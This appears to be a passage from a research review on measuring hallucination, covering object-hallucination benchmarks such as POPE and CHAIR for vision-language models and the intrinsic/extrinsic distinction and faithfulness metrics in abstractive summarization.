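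Li and colleagues proposed a test that needs no captions, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects come from one of three selections:

- random objects
- the most common objects in the data set
- the objects that most often appear together with those in the image

The last selection, called adversarial, was the hardest for most of the five models tested. InstructBLIP, the best of them, had F1 scores of 89.3 on random objects, 83.5 on common ones and 78.5 on adversarial ones. F1 combines precision (here, the share of "Yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms).

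Three of the models answered "Yes" to nearly everything. Always answering "Yes" gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 of

2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3, or 66.7

LLaVA's 68.7 on random objects was barely better than that, so an F1 score needs the share of "Yes" answers beside it.

POPE uses yes-or-no questions to measure whether a model recognizes objects, which is slightly different from measuring whether it invents them when writing. Li and colleagues found that two models' answers closely matched their captions. MiniGPT-4, for instance, answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned. But LLaVA-1.5 answered no when asked about objects in its own descriptions, and Sun and colleagues therefore warned that yes-or-no tests may underestimate hallucination in free writing.

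POPE has also become too easy. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected errors in the MSCOCO labels behind the questions, which substantially changed the ranking of models. Many models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, whether the object was present or absent. The model PaliGemma had been marked wrong for answering "Yes" to 137 of 4,500 questions about absent objects. *DASH* (2025) reexamined those 137 cases and found so many wrong or doubtful labels that it describes the benchmark as saturated.

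### CHAIR on long descriptions

Researchers still use both POPE and CHAIR. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, call POPE the most common benchmark for object hallucination and add CHAIR to cover captioning. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report both in *Not Blind but Silenced*. Papers now usually apply CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, so their scores are not comparable with those from 2018.

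Length has a large effect on CHAIRs because one absent object counts against the whole description. If each object mentioned had an independent 10% chance of being absent, a caption with n objects would contain a hallucination with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three objects and 57% for eight, even though accuracy per object is the same. In practice, objects mentioned later are also more likely to be absent. *Revis* (2026) reports that the CHAIRs of Qwen2.5-VL is 14% when descriptions are limited to 64 tokens and 31% when the limit is 512.

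Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, give figures for 11 models on 500 MSCOCO images, with the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." Four of the more recent models show why CHAIRs needs other scores beside it:

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 31.2% | 8.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 9.6% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.0% | 9.5% | 72.0% |
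| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59.4% | 10.9% | 75.3% |

The larger Qwen model does almost twice as badly as the smaller one on CHAIRs, but its individual mentions of objects are only slightly less reliable, and it finds many more of the objects in the images. InternVL2.5-26B does better than the smaller Qwen model on all three scores, so less hallucination does not always mean lower recall.

CHAIRi can mislead too, because it counts repeated mentions. When Jeong and colleagues removed a safeguard from their method for reducing hallucination, LLaVA-1.5 sometimes produced loops such as "bus, car, bus, car". Its CHAIRs score fell from 52.6% to 39.2%, which looks like an improvement, while its CHAIRi score rose from 15.6% to 29.7%.

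Shorter descriptions tend to score better on CHAIR, which complicates claims of progress. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 37% to 23% by adjusting a small set of its attention components. But the average description also shrank from 61 to 30 words, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Part of the gain is probably real, since the adjusted model still hallucinated less when both versions had the same token limit. Its descriptions were still shorter under that limit, however, and Sandhu and colleagues say the two versions have yet to be compared at equal length with human judges.

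Chen and colleagues applied CHAIR to newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their random-guessing baseline implies that, counting only the first mention of each object, about 21% of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B named and about 15% of those Gemma-4-E4B named were hallucinated.

They also compared methods that try to detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals with a rule that looks only at how late in the description a word comes. Averaged over six models, a randomly chosen hallucinated object came later than a randomly chosen real one about 80% of the time. The best detection method ranked such pairs correctly 81% of the time. Late words have more text before them, which fits the language-prior explanation, but a model may also mention the obvious objects first and the small or half-hidden ones, which are easier to get wrong, last.

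## Summaries that the document does not support

Human-written references often contain information that their sources lack. Researchers call this reference divergence, and systems trained on such references learn to add details they have no way of knowing. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) reports extra information in 62% of the references in WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with short biographical texts. One table gives a drummer's name, birthplace and dates, and the reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. An output that wrongly puts him in the Grateful Dead has a BLEU score of 0.79 out of 1, higher than the 0.73 for a correct output that calls him "a drummer from Seattle, Washington".

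Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, had already used the verb "hallucinates" for unsupported additions. Their systems wrote reports of basketball games from tables of statistics, and one report had the Houston Rockets winning "in front of their home crowd". This was wrong and had no support in the table, but the language prior presumably made it likely. To count errors, they trained a program to extract facts from the reports, such as a team's points, and checked those facts against the table. About 92% of the facts in human reports matched, compared with 47% to 71% for the neural systems. A template with blanks for names and numbers reached 99% but had the lowest BLEU score.

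*Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017), a paper on summarization, used the term "fake facts" rather than "hallucination". The researchers had a system condense the opening sentence of a news story into a headline. One sentence reported that officials had postponed the repatriation of Bosnian refugees, and the system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed". Of 100 sampled summaries, 27 contained fake facts. When the researchers also gave their system short statements extracted from the sentence, such as "repatriation was postponed friday", the number fell to 6.

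### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the definitions that later work builds on. A summary is hallucinated if it contains at least one span (a word or run of words) that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count. As in captioning, one unsupported item is enough, but in a summary it can be a date, a job title or an entire claim as well as an object.

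A summary without such a span is faithful. Maynez and colleagues also distinguish two types of hallucination by where the content comes from:

- An intrinsic hallucination uses terms or concepts from the document but misrepresents its information.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader could not infer from the document.

One example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral election. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines details from the article, which mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that he had held it.

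Another system wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". "Nigel" is not in the article, so it is extrinsic, and it is false. The name probably came from the language prior, because UKIP's best-known leader was Nigel Farage. A third system and the journalist who wrote the reference summary dated the election to 2016. The article doesn't give the year, so "2016" is also extrinsic, but it is true.

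The line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is less clear in another of their cases. An article mentions Barack Obama and the US presidency without saying that he holds the office, and a journalist's summary calls him "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues treat this as intrinsic, but the phrase is true, so it hardly misrepresents anything, and many readers would infer it anyway. If the article did not mention the office, the same phrase would be extrinsic. The label depends on which words the article contains, and it is a poor guide to whether the summary would mislead anyone.

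### An annotated sample of BBC articles

To measure how common each type is, Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories. The reference for each story is the introductory sentence that its journalist wrote, and a system has to produce a similar sentence from the rest of the article. They tested four systems:

- PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article
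- TCONVS2S, a convolutional network that also uses the article's topics
- TRANS2S, a Transformer trained only on XSum
- BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that starts from BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of general text

Three trained annotators marked the hallucinated words in each summary, including the journalists' own. Their word-level agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.67 and 0.73. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

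κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if annotators agreed on 85% of judgments where chance would give 50%, kappa would be 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

| Share of summaries | Journalists | BERTS2S | PTGEN | TCONVS2S | TRANS2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an intrinsic hallucination | 7.4% | 16.9% | 19.9% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
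| With an extrinsic hallucination | 73.1% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| With either type | 76.9% | 73.1% | 75.3% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Faithful | 23.1% | 26.9% | 24.7% | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Faithful or true | not assessed | 34.7% | 27.3% | 26.9% | 25.3% |

By this definition, the journalists hallucinated more often than two of the four systems, probably because an introductory sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports extrinsic hallucinations involving names and other entities in 35.9% of the same 500 references, and involving numbers in 18.2%. The definition therefore measures how far a summary departs from its document, not how often it is wrong. A system that reproduced every reference word for word would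 have a perfect ROUGE score and a hallucination rate of 76.9%.

The systems' extrinsic rates are close to the journalists' rate, as we would expect if the systems had learned from the references to add details but lacked the journalists' knowledge. The systems' intrinsic rates are more than twice the journalists', and this difference is better evidence of a fault in the systems because learning from the references explains less of it.

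### How many additions were false

Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, counting whole summaries rather than individual additions. In a second round, three annotators checked each hallucinated summary using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators found support for all of its information, so a true addition counted as erroneous if anything else in the summary was false. A fifth system, which the researchers left out of the annotation because of its poor ROUGE scores, correctly dated the London election to 2016 but attributed the candidacy to a nonexistent MP, "Zac Goldwin". The researchers call that summary "not factual".

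The researchers presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and did not check them, so the figure covers only the systems. The paper's appendix gives the share of all 500 summaries that had an extrinsic hallucination but were still true. For BERTS2S this was 6.6%, while 64.1% had an extrinsic hallucination, so about 90% of the summaries with one were erroneous. (The main text mistakenly gives 6.6% as the share of BERTS2S's hallucinations that were factual.) For the other three systems, between 93% and 97% were erroneous. Requiring three annotators to agree probably made little difference, because agreement on these judgments was high, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91.

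The researchers sent 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries to the second round, the truth check, but the rates in the table imply that only about 1,530 contained a hallucination. The paper does not explain the gap. A mark from a single annotator may have been enough to send a summary to the truth check, in which case only about 7% of the system summaries had no marks.

### Entailment and other automatic measures

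One text entails another if a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, then applied it to the articles and summaries. Its entailment score correlated with the human judgments of faithfulness at 0.431, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The classifier was still unreliable. It labeled 20.0% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting the article, although the annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%.

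A measure based on question answering did much worse, with a correlation of 0.044. It generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. One summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The measure generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article, and so missed the hallucination.

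Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found nearly the opposite in *FEQA*. Of the measures they tested, including entailment, only their question-answering measure correlated with human judgments on XSum. They used a different question generator and excluded meaningless sentences, so the disagreement may come more from the implementations and samples than from the difference between question answering and entailment.

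Entailment can also help choose a summary. When Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment score, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that a system could easily exploit the score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails, and recommend using it with a measure such as ROUGE.

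### The dispute over true additions

Maynez and colleagues argue that hallucinations are acceptable if they improve a summary and are true given the document and background knowledge. A lively sports report, for instance, draws on an understanding of the game. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about this, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* still found no agreement in 2022. It describes tolerance for hallucination in summarization as very low and additions as risky because the source can't confirm them.

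Dhingra and colleagues had taken the stricter view in their work on tables. They told human raters to count any extra information against a text "even if it is true/valuable information". The instructions also covered naturalness and informativeness, and the raters who followed them scored the best system's texts higher than the human references.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies strict faithfulness to documents that may contain false claims. Under its rubric, a summary that corrects such a claim is not faithful. The correction would also fail under the more permissive rule, because annotators in the BBC study had to class any summary that contradicted its document as not factual. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false. The last row of the BBC table does not distinguish this case, since it includes every faithful summary without a separate check of whether it is true.

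Replacing unsupported details can also make a summary worse. Chen and colleagues replaced unsupported names and numbers with others of the same kind from the article. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share that was faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%, and extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. One summary correctly said that former German chancellor Helmut Kohl died at 87, but the article didn't give his age, and the method changed it to 39.

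The dispute is largely about what a summary is for. The strict rule better serves someone who needs to know what a contract says, but a news reader may benefit from a correct date that the article left out. The choice made only a modest difference for the systems of 2020, as accepting true additions raised the share of acceptable BERTS2S summaries from 26.9% to 34.7%.

### How the definitions changed

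*FEQA* uses "hallucination" more narrowly: its annotators applied the label only to information absent from the source, and labeled information that conflicts with the source as contradiction. Hallucination was more common in systems trained on XSum, while contradiction was more common in those trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories. The CNN and Daily Mail references stay much closer to the articles' wording, so this pattern fits the explanation based on reference divergence.

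*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes the test. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is something the source neither supports nor contradicts. The survey cites Maynez and colleagues for these types, but their test was whether the content came from the document. Several cases therefore change type:

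| Content of the summary | Definition of 2020 | Survey's definition | Label in *FEQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucination |
| "President Obama" | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucination |
| The correct year, 2016, missing from the article | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucination |
| A re-election in 2007, when the article says 2011 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Contradiction |
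| A death on the date that the article gives for the person's birth | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Contradiction |

The survey's version is easier to apply because it requires only comparing meanings, not judging where a system got its words. It also closely matches the labels of an entailment classifier, with intrinsic hallucinations corresponding to "contradiction" and extrinsic ones to "neutral". *HAD* (2025), which presents a set of hallucination detectors, repeats the survey's version.

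Chatbots often answer without a source document, so "unverifiable from the source" would cover almost everything they write. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the survey, therefore redefined the terms again. It defines intrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the input, either because they contradict it or because it doesn't support them. Extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes them.

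In one example, a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked what the document says commits an intrinsic hallucination, even though Paris is the true location. A model with training data ending in 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest host is out of date but not hallucinating. A model that describes a bookstore that doesn't exist commits an extrinsic hallucination.

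For summaries, this puts most of the earlier extrinsic cases under "intrinsic", including the correct "2016". The types can also overlap, since "Nigel Goldsmith" has no support in the article and presumably none in the training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia, and they also ask about invented things that no training data could cover. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses their tests for extrinsic hallucination and calls the Wikipedia assumption a documented approximation.

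### Measurements on newer models

The BBC annotations are still used, now mostly to test whether a model can detect hallucinations. *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 items based on them, in which a model is given an article and a summary and classifies the summary as supported or unsupported by the article.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives the rates at which 12 models hallucinate in their own writing, from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. A language model shown human-annotated examples did the grading. These rates are far below those of the 2020 systems, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The 2020 systems had learned from XSum's divergent references, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the paper behind the poster, pools summaries with answers to questions and texts written from data.

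Unsupported additions remain a problem in specialized summaries. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, but agreement between annotators could not be measured because there was only one.

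Human labels for whole summaries can also make models look more faithful than they are. *Averaging Bias* (2026) looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful in four benchmarks. Five language models all flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked a sample of the flagged sentences against their documents and found that 50% to 89% were unfaithful.
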